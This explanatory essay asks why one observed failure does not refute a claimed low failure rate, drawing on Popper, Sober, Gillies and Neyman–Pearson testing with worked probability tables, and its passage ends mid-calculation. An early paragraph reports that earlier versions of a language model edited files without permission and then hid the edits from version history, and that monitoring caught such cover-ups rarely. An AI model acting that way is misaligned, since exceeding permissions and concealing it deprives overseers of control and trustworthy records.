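# Why a single observed failure does not falsify a claimed low failure rate

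## Why one failure refutes "never fails" but not "rarely fails"

A failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, under stated conditions, ends in a stated kind of failure. Engineers quote failure rates for aircraft, vehicles and software, often as a ceiling of one failure in a given number of flights, miles or uses. A low-rate claim sets this ceiling very low but still allows for failures. A universal claim, such as "this system never fails", allows none, so a single failure refutes it. How much one failure counts against a low-rate claim depends on the rest of the record, chiefly the number of uses. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers have worked on this difference since the 1930s.

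Suppose a manufacturer claims that its system's failure rate p is at most one failure per million uses (p ≤ 10^-6). A customer then uses the system and it fails. That failure would refute a claim that the system never fails, but the manufacturer's actual claim may still be true.

In its April 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic described cases in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission, then took steps to keep its edits out of the version history. Anthropic also reported that its automated monitoring had found clear cover-ups by those earlier versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, its programming tool. The fact that some cover-ups happened doesn't contradict that rate. There is still good reason to doubt the figure,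 because it counts only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic added that the rate might be higher in other kinds of deployment.

### What the failure contradicts

One failure refutes "never fails" by modus tollens: if X then Y; not Y; therefore not X. "Every use succeeds" entails that use number 4,817 succeeds, so if that use failed, the claim is false, however many other uses succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the general form. "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X", so a single A that is not X refutes it. The same article distinguishes this logic from scientific practice, where an apparent counterexample may come from a biased observer or a faulty measurement. A logged failure, for example, may come from a broken sensor. The refutation is therefore decisive only once everyone agrees that the failure occurred.

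One failure does not refute p ≤ 10^-6 by modus tollens, because the claim does not entail that use number 4,817 succeeds. It entails only that the use succeeds with a probability of at least 0.999999, which is consistent with a failure on that use. Two failures in a row, which have a probability of 10^-12 when p = 10^-6, are also consistent with the claim, and so are ten in a row. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) makes the general point that propositional information rules out possibilities, whereas a random sample is often logically compatible with every possible probability distribution. The customer's failure removes only p = 0 from the manufacturer's range, leaving every rate above zero up to one in a million.

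"At most once per million uses" is best read as a claim about probability. Someone could also read it as a count, meaning that no block of a million uses will ever contain more than one failure. That would be a universal claim, and a second failure in the same block would contradict it. It would also poorly describe a system whose failure rate really is one in a million, because such a system fails two or more times in about 26% of million-use blocks.

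### How the number of uses changes the picture

To say how surprising a failure is, one needs a model of how failures arise. The simplest is a series of independent trials: each use fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one use has no effect on the others. The chance of exactly k failures in n uses then follows the binomial formula

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n uses are the failures. The chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

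A simpler approximation works when p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, and when p is one in a million, everything after the first term is negligible. So (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), and the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−np). Even at ten million uses, the approximation for the chance of no failure is off by only about five parts in a million. The same step turns the binomial formula into the Poisson formula, e^(−np) × (np)^k / k!, which depends on n and p only through their product, the expected number of failures.

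The table sets p at exactly 10^-6, the highest rate that the manufacturer's claim allows.

| Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| about 51,300 | 0.051 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.045% |

If the claim is true, a customer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of seeing a failure within a hundred uses. Over ten million uses at the ceiling rate, at least one failure is almost certain, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. The last column shows that only one failure in ten million uses would also be very unlikely if p were exactly 10^-6, because about ten would be expected. One failure in ten million uses is therefore evidence of a rate well below the ceiling, and the manufacturer could cite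 it in support of the claim.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table occurs in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of a thousand queries has one chance in a thousand of showing any failure, while a billion queries in a day would produce about a thousand failures. A failure in the test is therefore much stronger evidence against the claimed rate than a failure in deployment, even if the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones.

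Jones and colleagues also give the formula for uses with unequal risks. If use i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i), which reduces to the equal-risk formula when every p_i is the same. When the probabilities are small, the result is close to 1 − e^(−s), where s is the sum of the p_i, so it hardly matters how the risk is spread across uses. Suppose that one query in a thousand carries a one-in-a-thousand risk and the rest carry none. The average risk is again one in a million, and the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is again about 63%.

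Dependence between uses causes larger errors in the table. If each fault spoils ten uses in a row and the failure rate is still one in a million, a fault occurs only once in ten million uses on average, and the chance of seeing any failure in a million uses drops from 63% to about 9.5%. The first failure might take a long time to appear and then be followed immediately by several more. It would be a mistake to count those ten failures as ten separate pieces of evidence, because they come from a single fault.

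A failure that is surprising in the table's top row may be unsurprising once other customers' uses are counted. The statistician Ronald Fisher, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, wrote that the "one chance in a million" will occur "with no less and no more than its appropriate frequency". He concluded that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon. Suppose ten thousand customers each use the manufacturer's system a hundred times. That makes a million uses, so at the ceiling rate they should expect one failure. The customer who experiences it is in the situation described by the first row and has reason to be surprised, while an observer who can see all ten thousand customers is in the situation described by the fourth row and has no such reason.

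### Why improbable is not the same as refuted

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002) that modus tollens has no valid probabilistic version, however improbable the event. Applied to the first row, that version would be: if the claim is true, this failure almost certainly won't happen; it happened; so the claim is almost certainly false. Sober was responding to the argument that complex biological traits must come from a designer because evolutionary theory makes them improbable, but his point applies generally. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal, shuffled deck is 1 in 52, yet nobody who draws it concludes that the deck is probably abnormal.

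Even an extremely improbable record does not refute a claim. In Sober's example, a roulette wheel is spun 3,800 times and lands on double zero 100 times, exactly as often as the correct theory of the wheel leads one to expect, yet the probability of that particular sequence of results is minute. Similarly, if the manufacturer's system is used ten million times and fails at the ceiling rate, ten failures are expected, but the probability that they occur on the ten particular uses observed is about 4.5 × 10^-65. Rejecting a claim whenever the exact record is improbable enough would therefore mean rejecting every low-rate claim, including the true ones, once the record grew long.

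On Sober's account, the question is whether some other hypothesis makes the observation more probable. He borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001%, or one in a million. A ball drawn at random turns out to be white. That was improbable even with the 2% urn, but it is still strong evidence that the valet brought that urn, because a white ball was 20,000 times less probable from the other.

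The figure of 20,000 is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. According to the Law of Likelihood, a result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Sober restricts this law to hypotheses that only make observations more or less probable. If a hypothesis entails an observation that does not occur, the hypothesis is false, whether or not it has a rival. One failure therefore refutes "never fails", but not the manufacturer's claim, which only makes failures improbable.

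In *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, Widaman argues that modus tollens with probabilistic premises still has force in statistical tests, even though it is not logically valid. Whether this is right matters less for claims of a low failure rate, because there is nearly always a rival hypothesis that would make an early failure unsurprising, such as that the system fails once in a hundred uses.

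A likelihood ratio measures the evidence. To get from there to how believable the claim now is, one needs Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this expression for one hypothesis by the same expression for another cancels P(E), which leaves the ratio of their P(E given H) values times the ratio of their P(H) values.

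Suppose an engineer considers only two possibilities: the system is sound and its failure rate p is one in a million, as claimed, or a bad component has raised p to one in a hundred. Before any testing, she gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the system is sound. She then sees exactly one failure in the first hundred uses. The probability of that result is about 37% with the bad component and about 0.01% with a sound system, so the likelihood ratio is about 3,700. Her odds are now 3.7 to 1 in favor of the bad component, which makes it about 79% probable. A more trusting engineer who used the same likelihood ratio but started at a million to 1 would still give odds of about 270 to 1 that the system is sound.

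If the record covers a thousand uses, still with exactly one failure, the comparison changes. A rate of one in a hundred would have produced about ten failures on average, and the probability of exactly one is only 0.044%. At the manufacturer's rate of one in a million, that probability is about 0.1%. Because of the 999 successes, the record now slightly favours the manufacturer's claim over this particular rival. The two rates fit equally well at around 918 uses. But the claim is not yet safe, because a rate of one in a thousand makes the record about 370 times more probable than the manufacturer's rate does. Whether the failure is evidence against the claim therefore depends on the number of uses and the competing rate.

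### How much of the old asymmetry survives

One genuine failure refutes "never fails", but no number of successes proves it. An existential claim such as "unicorns exist" can be proved by one sighting but is hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* observes that failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none in another. A low-rate claim can also be true despite a counterexample, but unlike an existential claim, it cannot be proved by any finite record. A million uses without a failure are logically compatible with a failure rate of 0.01, just as a failure on the first use is compatible with a rate of 10^-6.

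So the part that vanishes is the decisiveness of refutation. The impossibility of proof stays where it was.

Refuting a claimed low failure rate can still take far fewer uses than supporting it. Suppose the true rate is one in a hundred. The first failure then comes at the hundredth use on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 63% within a hundred uses and 95% within three hundred. If the manufacturer's claim of at most one in a million were true, the chance of any failure within three hundred uses would be at most 0.03%. A tester who wants more than one failure before rejecting the claim doesn't need many more uses. The probability of two or more failures in three hundred uses is about 80% at the true rate and less than one in 20 million under the claim. Such a result wouldn't logically contradict the claim, but in practice it would be enough to reject it. Supporting the claim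 takes about three million uses without a failure, because a shorter test would be too likely to show no failures even if the rate were slightly above the claimed maximum.

Genin and Kelly make a closely related idea exact. They allow a method to make mistakes, provided that its chance of error stays below a chosen bound. A hypothesis is then verifiable if, for any such bound, some sequence of tests keeps the chance of accepting the hypothesis below the bound when it is false, and has a chance of accepting it that approaches 1 when it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable. Under mild conditions, they prove that the verifiable hypotheses are precisely the open sets of a certain topology. For a single failure rate, a set of values is open if, for every value in it, all possible rates close enough to that value are also in the set. The hypothesis "p > 10^-6" is therefore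 open, but "p ≤ 10^-6" is not, because it includes 10^-6 but excludes the rates just above it, which no finite sample can distinguish from 10^-6. By this standard, the manufacturer's claim is refutable but not verifiable, and the same is true of "never fails".

A critic could fairly object that this formal asymmetry depends on small changes in wording. Changing "at most one in a million" to "less than one in a million" makes the set of allowed rates open, so the claim becomes verifiable and is no longer refutable. No buyer would notice the change, and the two claims differ only if the rate is exactly one in a million. The standard also puts no limit on how many uses the tests may need, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes it as a relatively lax notion of verifiability. The claim that the failure rate is exactly zero does not depend on wording in this way, because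 it excludes every positive rate, however small. When the claimed maximum is above zero, the number of uses needed to test the claim matters more to the argument than the topology does.

The amount of testing needed to refute the claim depends on how wrong it is. Suppose the true rate is two in a million, double the claimed maximum. The first failure then arrives after half a million uses on average, and by that point a system that just met the claim would have had a 39% chance of failing too, so the failure gives little reason to reject the claim. Distinguishing the two rates requires counting many failures. Over ten million uses, the claim allows for ten on average and the true rate produces twenty. A tester who rejects the claim at sixteen or more failures will wrongly reject a true claim at most 4.9% of the time and will catch this false one 84% of the time. By contrast, a system with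 a true rate of one in a hundred million has a 97% chance of getting through three million uses without a failure, which is all the support the manufacturer needs.

Supporting a low-rate claim that is true by a wide margin can take fewer uses than rejecting one that is false by a factor of two, three million compared with ten million. This could not happen with "never fails", because no finite record can establish it. A failure always counts against "never fails", but one failure in ten million uses supports "at most one in a million". Someone who cites a failure against a low-rate claim must therefore also say how many uses there were, which a critic of "never fails" does not need to do.

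Each of these figures also depends on a choice. The tester wrongly rejects 4.9% of true claims, but could have lowered that rate to 1% or one in a million with more uses. The probability formulas don't determine which rate to use. In 1934 Popper proposed that scientists set it by a rule.

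## 1934: Popper's rule for rejecting probability statements

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some observation could refute it. He also saw that no observation could refute a probability statement, although physicists use such statements constantly and sometimes reject them. He wrote that this "will at first seem an almost insuperable objection" to his account of scientific method. The book translates one he published in Vienna in 1934 and adds later notes, so it contains both his first answer to the objection and his later reconsideration of it.

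Popper gave the example of a coin that is claimed to be equally likely to land heads or tails, but lands heads on every toss. In practice, everyone would drop the claim. Yet the run of heads doesn't logically contradict it, because a run of any length remains possible. The claim even implies that such a run will almost certainly occur in a long enough series. Several such runs don't contradict the claim either, since a defender can describe them as parts of one longer unlucky stretch. A manufacturer who claims at most one failure per million uses has the same defence. If the system fails ten times in its first thousand uses, the manufacturer can call this a bad start to a history of many billions of uses.

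Popper accepted that probability statements had empirical content because physicists had made so many successful predictions with them. He would not ask how probable the claim had become, as an engineer does when she updates her odds by Bayes' rule. Deborah Mayo, whose own theory of testing builds on his, notes in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2019) that he denied scientists want highly probable hypotheses. He thought they wanted bold hypotheses and severe attempts to refute them.

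### What a probability statement implies

In 1934 Popper understood probabilities as frequencies, though he later took them to be propensities, the tendencies of a physical set-up. On the frequency view, "the next throw of this die has a 1/6 probability of being a five" means that fives make up a sixth of a class of throws to which the next one belongs. The mathematician Richard von Mises had defined probability as the limit that the relative frequency approaches in an endless random sequence. By "random" he meant that no gambling system for picking out favourable throws would change the limit. Popper dropped the assumption that such a limit must exist, but he kept the endless sequences.

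This is why a finite record cannot contradict a probability. Suppose a system fails k times in its first n uses and j times in the next m. Its failure frequency is then (k + j)/(n + m). As m grows, k and n stay fixed and matter less, so the frequency approaches whatever value j/m approaches. The results of the first n uses therefore don't affect the limit, however large n is.

According to Popper, a probability statement neither implies nor contradicts any "basic statement", his term for a report that an observable event occurred at a particular place and time. It does imply something weaker. If the failure rate is exactly one in a million, then after any use there will be another failure at some later point. This prediction has no deadline, so ten million uses without a failure don't contradict it. Counting could refute the prediction that another failure will follow within ten million uses,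 but the failure rate doesn't imply that prediction. Evidence can therefore support a probability statement to some degree, when the predicted events occur, but cannot contradict it.

Two probability statements can contradict each other, however, because Popper required each property in a random sequence to have only one probability. A failure rate of one in a hundred is incompatible with a rate of at most one in a million, even though every finite record is compatible with both. Anyone who accepts that the system fails once in a hundred uses must, by ordinary deduction, reject the manufacturer's claim.

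Chance can be used to explain away much more than a few failures. Popper imagined particles that move at random. There is a tiny chance that all the particles in some region will, for a while, move exactly as the law of gravity requires. In a long enough history such a period will almost certainly occur, so someone could "explain" gravity by saying that we happen to live in one. The same explanation works for any regularity, so Popper considered it metaphysical and useless to science. He concluded that scientists must restrict how they use probability statements.

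### Neglecting extreme improbabilities

The restriction he proposed was a decision never to explain reproducible regularities as accumulations of accidents. In practice, this means neglecting extremely small probabilities.

Popper worked out the details for effects like gas pressure, which results from a very large number of molecular collisions. He relied on Bernoulli's theorem, under which the relative frequency of an outcome in n independent trials will lie within a chosen distance δ of its probability, except with some small probability ε that shrinks towards zero as n grows. To use the theorem as a test, a physicist has to decide how close the agreement must be (δ), how many events are enough (n) and how small a probability to neglect (ε). The precision of the instruments determines δ, since nobody can check for closer agreement than they can measure. Once δ is fixed, each value of n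 corresponds to one value of ε, so the physicist only has to decide how small ε must be.

Popper answered that the choice of ε hardly matters when n is enormous, because ε can change by several orders of magnitude while δ barely changes. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable results then depends on the precision of measurement rather than on anyone's preference.

This answer works less well for rare failures. The table applies three choices of ε to the claim of at most one failure per million uses. Each entry is the smallest number k for which the probability of k or more failures is below ε, assuming that uses are independent and the rate is exactly one in a million.

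| Largest probability neglected (ε) | Failures needed in a million uses | Failures needed in a trillion uses |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6 | about 1,003,100 |
| One in a million | 10 | about 1,004,800 |
| One in a trillion | 15 | about 1,007,000 |

Over a trillion uses, the highest threshold is only about 0.4% above the lowest, so a tester could leave ε vague, as Popper's physicist does. Over a million uses, the highest threshold is two and a half times the lowest, so eight failures would be enough to reject the claim if ε is one in a thousand, but not if it is one in a million. Few products other than software reach a trillion uses, so for most low-rate claims someone has to choose ε.

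Popper's rule resembles the older Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. According to this principle, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. The principle does not apply to the exact sequence of results from Sober's roulette wheel, which was also extremely improbable, because nobody had named that sequence beforehand.

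Popper quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington, who wrote that some things never happen because they are impossible and others because they are too improbable, but Popper preferred not to say whether extremely improbable things happen, since no test could settle it. He allowed that the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly withdraw into one part of it. But he argued that nobody could make this happen again at will, so a physicist who saw it could never rule out a mistake in the observation and shouldn't treat it as a physical effect. Requiring reproduction has much the same result as Cournot's condition, because anyone who sets out to reproduce a deviation has specified it before the trial begins.

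### When a failure becomes a reproducible effect

Popper required reproducibility for ordinary theories too. He wrote that a few stray observations that contradict a theory will hardly lead scientists to reject it. They reject it once they have a reproducible effect, described by a "falsifying hypothesis" that has passed tests. One of his examples was Michelson's experiment, which looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. The physicist Dayton Miller repeated the experiment at Mount Wilson between 1921 and 1926 and reported an effect. Later tests again found none, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error.

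The biologist Joseph Woodger asked Popper how many times an effect has to recur before it counts as reproducible. Popper replied that in some cases it need not recur at all. A family of white ravens living in the New York zoo, for example, would show that not all ravens are black. If the birds died before a sceptic arrived, the sceptic could still question witnesses and examine documents. By this standard, one well-documented failure refutes the claim "this system never fails". Refuting a claimed low failure rate requires a reproducible failure rate above the claimed maximum.

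One failure is not enough for a customer to reject a claimed failure rate under Popper's rule. Suppose she writes down what she did, repeats the same steps three times, and the system fails every time. If each repeat had at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of three failures would be at most 10^-18. Under Popper's rule, she should then reject the claimed rate for uses that follow those steps. Other customers can check her result by repeating the steps.

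Whether the manufacturer's overall claim is false depends on how often users follow those steps. If one use in ten thousand follows them and every such use fails, the overall failure rate is at least one in ten thousand, a hundred times the claimed maximum. If only one use in ten million follows them, they add one failure per ten million uses, and the claim could still be true even though anyone can produce the failure on demand. A falsifying hypothesis must therefore include the share of uses affected as well as the steps to refute the overall claim.

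Sometimes a system fails far too often but nobody can make it fail on demand. If it fails at random once in a hundred uses, ten repetitions of the customer's steps will produce no failure about 90% of the time, so ten successes don't justify dismissing her original failure as a stray occurrence. Popper discussed a similar case in physics, Brownian movement, the irregular motion of small particles suspended in a fluid. Nobody can reproduce a particular jump, but the fluctuations recur and so count as a reproducible effect. Similarly, a tester who runs the faulty system in batches of a thousand uses will repeatedly find about ten failures per batch. At the claimed rate, at most about one batch in a thousand would contain any failure.

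On this account, the evidence against the manufacturer's claim is strongest when it supports a specific rival claim, such as one failure in a hundred uses. That brings Popper closer to Sober's view that evidence counts against a hypothesis only by favouring another. Popper remarked that scientists usually have a replacement ready before they refute a hypothesis. Unlike Sober, he held that the replacement, once accepted, contradicts the old hypothesis outright.

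### Why the rule is a convention

Probability theory gives the figure of 10^-18 for the customer's three failures, but it does not imply that anyone may neglect a probability that small. Popper classed neglecting it as a rule of method, and he compared such rules to those of chess. They define the game of science, but few people would call them logic. He did not think they were arbitrary, because he wanted all of them to help ensure that no scientific statement was protected from refutation. The rule about small probabilities does this directly, because without it the manufacturer could blame bad luck for any number of failures.

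Popper thought that scientists rely on decisions even when they accept an ordinary observation. They can always test a report further, and an observer's experience may cause people to accept the report but cannot prove it true. Scientists eventually stop testing when they reach reports that are easy to check and that they agree on. Popper compared this to a trial by jury, in which the jurors follow a set procedure to decide what happened and the judge applies the law to their verdict. The jurors' decision doesn't make the verdict true, and the rules allow for revising it.

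Investigators who reject "this system never fails" therefore make one such decision, that the system really did fail, and the rejection follows logically. To reject "at most one failure per million uses", they must also decide that the record is too improbable to attribute to chance. In the second case, they could be right about every logged failure and still reject a true claim.

### Whether rejection by convention is falsification

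The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, treated this additional decision as typical of what he called methodological falsificationism. He contrasted it with dogmatic falsificationism, which holds that facts can prove a theory false and would have to exclude every probabilistic theory from science, because no finite sample can disprove one. Methodological falsificationists can keep these theories by adopting rejection rules, under which they agree to treat some statistical evidence as "inconsistent" with a theory. Lakatos thought the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had based their whole approach to testing on this philosophy.

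Lakatos put "inconsistent" and "falsified" in inverted commas because a theory that scientists reject in this way may still be true. They risk eliminating a true theory and accepting a false one. For a low-rate claim, the risk of rejecting a true claim is easy to calculate. Suppose a tester rejects the manufacturer's claim if there are six or more failures in a million uses. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the tester will wrongly reject the claim about 0.06% of the time, and less often if the true rate is lower.

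Popper would probably reply, as he wrote in his book, that no one can conclusively disprove any theory, because its defenders can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. Someone who insists on strict disproof will never learn from experience, so it would be unreasonable to demand it of probability statements alone. In a later note he suggested that scientists might expect to refute a probabilistic hypothesis even more confidently than a non-probabilistic one, because almost all possible large samples would count strongly against it.

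This is a good defence of using conventions, but rejecting a theory is still different from proving it false, as Lakatos pointed out. "Falsification" is a reasonable name for rejecting a low-rate claim only if people remember that the rejection may be wrong. Lakatos also quotes Popper as saying that scientists generally regard a falsification as final if others can test it, which doesn't suit a rule that will sometimes reject true claims. Popper's comparison with a jury is more apt because a court can overturn a jury's verdict.

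Rubin (2025), writing about the failure of many published findings to replicate, distinguishes Popper's approach from the position that Lakatos described, "naïve methodological falsificationism". He considers only the latter problematic in itself, though he thinks that following Popper may have added to the sense of crisis about these failures.

Popper also left open who should decide how improbable is improbable enough. In 1934 he could leave this to physicists, because their instruments largely determined the answer. In a later note he called closeness of fit a matter of degree and said that determining the degree was one of the main problems of mathematical statistics. But statistics alone can't settle a disagreement between a manufacturer who wants to allow fourteen failures in a million uses and a buyer who will tolerate only five. If they wait until eight failures have occurred, each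 can pick the threshold that gives the verdict they want, so they need to agree on it before the test. Lakatos attributes a similar code of honour to falsificationists, who name in advance the result that would make them give up a theory. Popper never gave a general numerical threshold for his rule. In a note added in 1972, he referred readers to a new solution by the philosopher Donald Gillies.

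## From 1971: Gillies's falsifying rule and its critics

Gillies (1971), in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, kept Popper's idea that scientists reject probability statements by convention, and proposed a rule for when they should do so. Statisticians had already been rejecting hypotheses for decades using Fisher's significance test and the test Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Gillies's rule resembles Fisher's test, and he argued at length against Neyman and Pearson's.

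### Fisher's test and the Neyman–Pearson test

A significance test starts from a single hypothesis, the null hypothesis. Fisher wrote that experiments exist to give the facts "a chance of disproving the null hypothesis" (quoted in Amoretti, 2026, *Analogies and differences between the logic behind statistical hypothesis testing*). The tester picks something to measure, such as the number of failures, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Fisher reasoned that if the p-value is very small, either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. Many testers set the threshold at 5%.

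For the manufacturer's claim of at most one failure per million uses, the natural null hypothesis is a rate of exactly one in a million, because any lower rate makes high counts less probable. In a test of a million uses, the p-value is 63% for one failure, 26% for two, 8% for three and 1.9% for four. A tester using the 5% level therefore rejects the claim only if there are four or more failures. A single failure would be enough to reject it only in a test of about 51,000 uses or fewer.

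The p-value doesn't measure how likely the test was to catch a bad system. To calculate this, Neyman and Pearson asked the tester to name alternatives to the null hypothesis. The tester can then make two mistakes, rejecting a true claim or failing to reject a false one. The significance level limits the chance of rejecting a true claim. The power of the test is the chance of rejecting a false one, which depends on the true failure rate. Mayo and Cox (2010), in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference*, explain an error probability as the proportion of tests that would end in rejection if testers repeated the same procedure many times.

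The table compares two thresholds for a million independent uses. A threshold of six corresponds to neglecting probabilities below one in a thousand.

| True failures per million uses | Chance of rejection at four or more | Chance of rejection at six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 73% | 38% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% |

A tester who rejects at four failures will almost always catch a system that fails ten times as often as claimed, but will miss six out of seven systems that fail twice as often as claimed. Raising the threshold to six nearly eliminates wrong rejections, but the tester will then miss most systems that fail five times as often as claimed.

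Neyman and Pearson treated this as a decision problem. Birnbaum (1977) recalls their standard example, a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample and must decide whether to sell the whole batch. The manufacturer can estimate what each mistake would cost and set the threshold accordingly. A scientist who only wants to know whether a hypothesis is false usually has no such costs on which to base a threshold.

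Naming alternatives also explains why testers reject at high counts rather than at some other set of improbable results. Alain Content, a psycholinguist who teaches statistics, raised this puzzle in a letter that Gelman (2016), in *The Notorious N.H.S.T. presents*, published: what justifies including results more extreme than the one observed? Neyman and Pearson had an answer. Let p be the claimed maximum and r some higher rate. Dividing the probability of k failures in n uses at rate r by its probability at rate p gives approximately

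(r/p)^k × e^(−n(r − p)).

Since r is greater than p, this ratio rises with every additional failure, so more failures favour the higher rate more strongly, whichever higher rate the tester has in mind. Rejecting the claimed rate at the highest failure counts therefore gives the greatest power for a given significance level. Fisher's test lacks this justification because it is defined without an alternative hypothesis.

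### Gillies's two conditions

Gillies's rule applies to a hypothesis that implies a probability for each value of some measured quantity. Under the rule, a scientist should regard the hypothesis as falsified if the observed value belongs to a set of values that together have a small probability and are each much less probable than the most probable value.

In a million uses at the claimed maximum failure rate, the most probable counts are zero and one failure, at about 37% each. One failure therefore cannot falsify the claim in a test of this length, because no count is more probable. Four failures have a probability of 1.5%, about 1/24 of the highest probability, and five have a probability of 0.3%, about 1/120 of it. The tester has to decide whether 1/24 is "much less".

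The comparison with the most probable value prevents some absurd rejections. If a thousand lottery tickets have equal chances, each has only a 0.1% chance of winning, but a win by ticket 437 is no reason to conclude that the draw was rigged. The win does not falsify the hypothesis of a fair draw under Gillies's rule, because ticket 437 was as likely to win as any other.

In a 1973 book, Gillies used the rule, rather than a definition like von Mises's, to connect probability with experiment. By his 2000 book, he understood probabilities as long-run propensities and still relied on a falsifying rule, according to a summary in *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 7* (2014).

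Gillies admitted that the Neyman–Pearson theory sometimes contradicted his rule, and argued that statisticians should give up the theory. Genin (2022) reports in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* that Gillies objected to the artificial limits the theory requires on the alternatives. This objection has some force for a claimed low failure rate. A tester who considers only constant failure rates leaves out the possibility that one fault spoils ten uses in a row. If a million uses contain ten failures, all consecutive, she will reject the claimed rate in favour of a higher constant one, although no constant rate would make such a cluster likely. Under Gillies's rule, a scientist needs no list of alternatives and can reject a hypothesis without saying what should replace it.

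### Neyman's paradox

In lectures published in 1952, Neyman had already identified a problem with any rule of this kind. Many different sets of results have the same small probability, so a tester who may choose any of them can reach whatever verdict she likes.

Suppose the system runs for 100 million uses and its failure rate is exactly one in a million, so that 100 failures are expected. The probability of 118 or more failures is about 4%, and so is the probability of exactly 100. A tester who rejects the hypothesis whenever the count falls in a chosen set with a probability below 5% could choose either set. If she chose the second, she would reject the hypothesis when she observed exactly the expected number of failures.

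The conflict can arise whatever the result. No single count in this example has a probability above 4%, so a hundred testers could each choose a different one as grounds for rejection. If one of those counts occurs, the tester who chose it will reject the hypothesis and the others will keep it. Genin credits Redhead's *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests* (1974) with the most dramatic form of the objection, in which competing conventions can disagree on every sample. The same journal had published Gillies's paper in 1971 and de Maré's *A Comment on Gillies's Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* in 1972.

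Gillies's comparison condition stops a tester from rejecting the claim because she saw exactly 100 failures, since that count is as probable as any. The condition works less well for continuous quantities. If a tester records how long the system runs before its first failure, and treats the number of uses as continuous, each exact value has probability zero. She has to compare probability densities instead, and these depend on the scale of measurement. At a rate of one in a million, the density of the waiting time is highest at zero and falls steadily after that. A failure within the first 10,000 uses therefore lies where the density is greatest, and Gillies's rule gives no reason to reject the claim. If she records the logarithm of the waiting time, the same failure gives her grounds to reject it. The density then peaks at a million uses and is only about a thirty-seventh as high at 10,000,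 and the chance of so early a failure is 1%.

Albert (2002), in *Resolving Neyman's Paradox*, proposed to stop treating observed quantities as continuous. Real instruments distinguish a limited number of values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities. This removes the dependence on scale, but the tester must still choose what to measure. If she plans to run the system 10,000 times and count failures, one failure has a 1% probability and is a hundred times less probable than none, so she can reject the claim. If she plans to stop at the first failure and it comes at use 10,000, she cannot reject it, because at a constant rate the first failure is no more likely to come at any later use.

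This is a serious weakness in a rule about failures. The Neyman–Pearson tester avoids it because a higher failure rate makes both a failure within 10,000 uses and a short wait for the first failure more probable. At the 5% level, she would reject the claim under either plan. Gillies was right that a list of alternatives may leave out the true one, but choosing a quantity without any alternative in mind seems worse.

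Genin points out that even with alternatives, usually no single test has the greatest power against all of them. If the claim is that the rate is exactly one in a million, for example, high counts are the best evidence of a higher rate and low counts the best evidence of a lower one, so no single test is best at detecting both. The manufacturer's claim avoids this problem because only higher rates contradict it.

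### Whether improbability is a reason to reject

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who defended the Bayesian approach, objected to the whole practice. They argued that improbable events happen constantly, so it does not follow from an improbable result that the hypothesis should be rejected. Sober makes the same point about modus tollens. Gillies could accept this, since his rule, like Popper's, was a rule of method. He could add that his second condition already protects a hypothesis from many everyday improbabilities, such as one ticket's win in a lottery. Neither reply explains why anyone should adopt the rule. Spielman (1974) concluded in *The Logic of Tests of Significance* that Fisher's reasoning is more cogent than its critics had realised, but that it doesn't logically support the conclusions people draw from it.

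Howson later gave an example in which rejecting improbable results leads to error nearly every time. Dethier, in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, sets it out. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it gives the wrong result 5% of the time, both for the sick and for the healthy. A randomly chosen person tests positive. That was improbable if the person is healthy, so a significance tester would apparently reject "healthy". Yet by Bayes' rule the probability of disease is only

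(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019.

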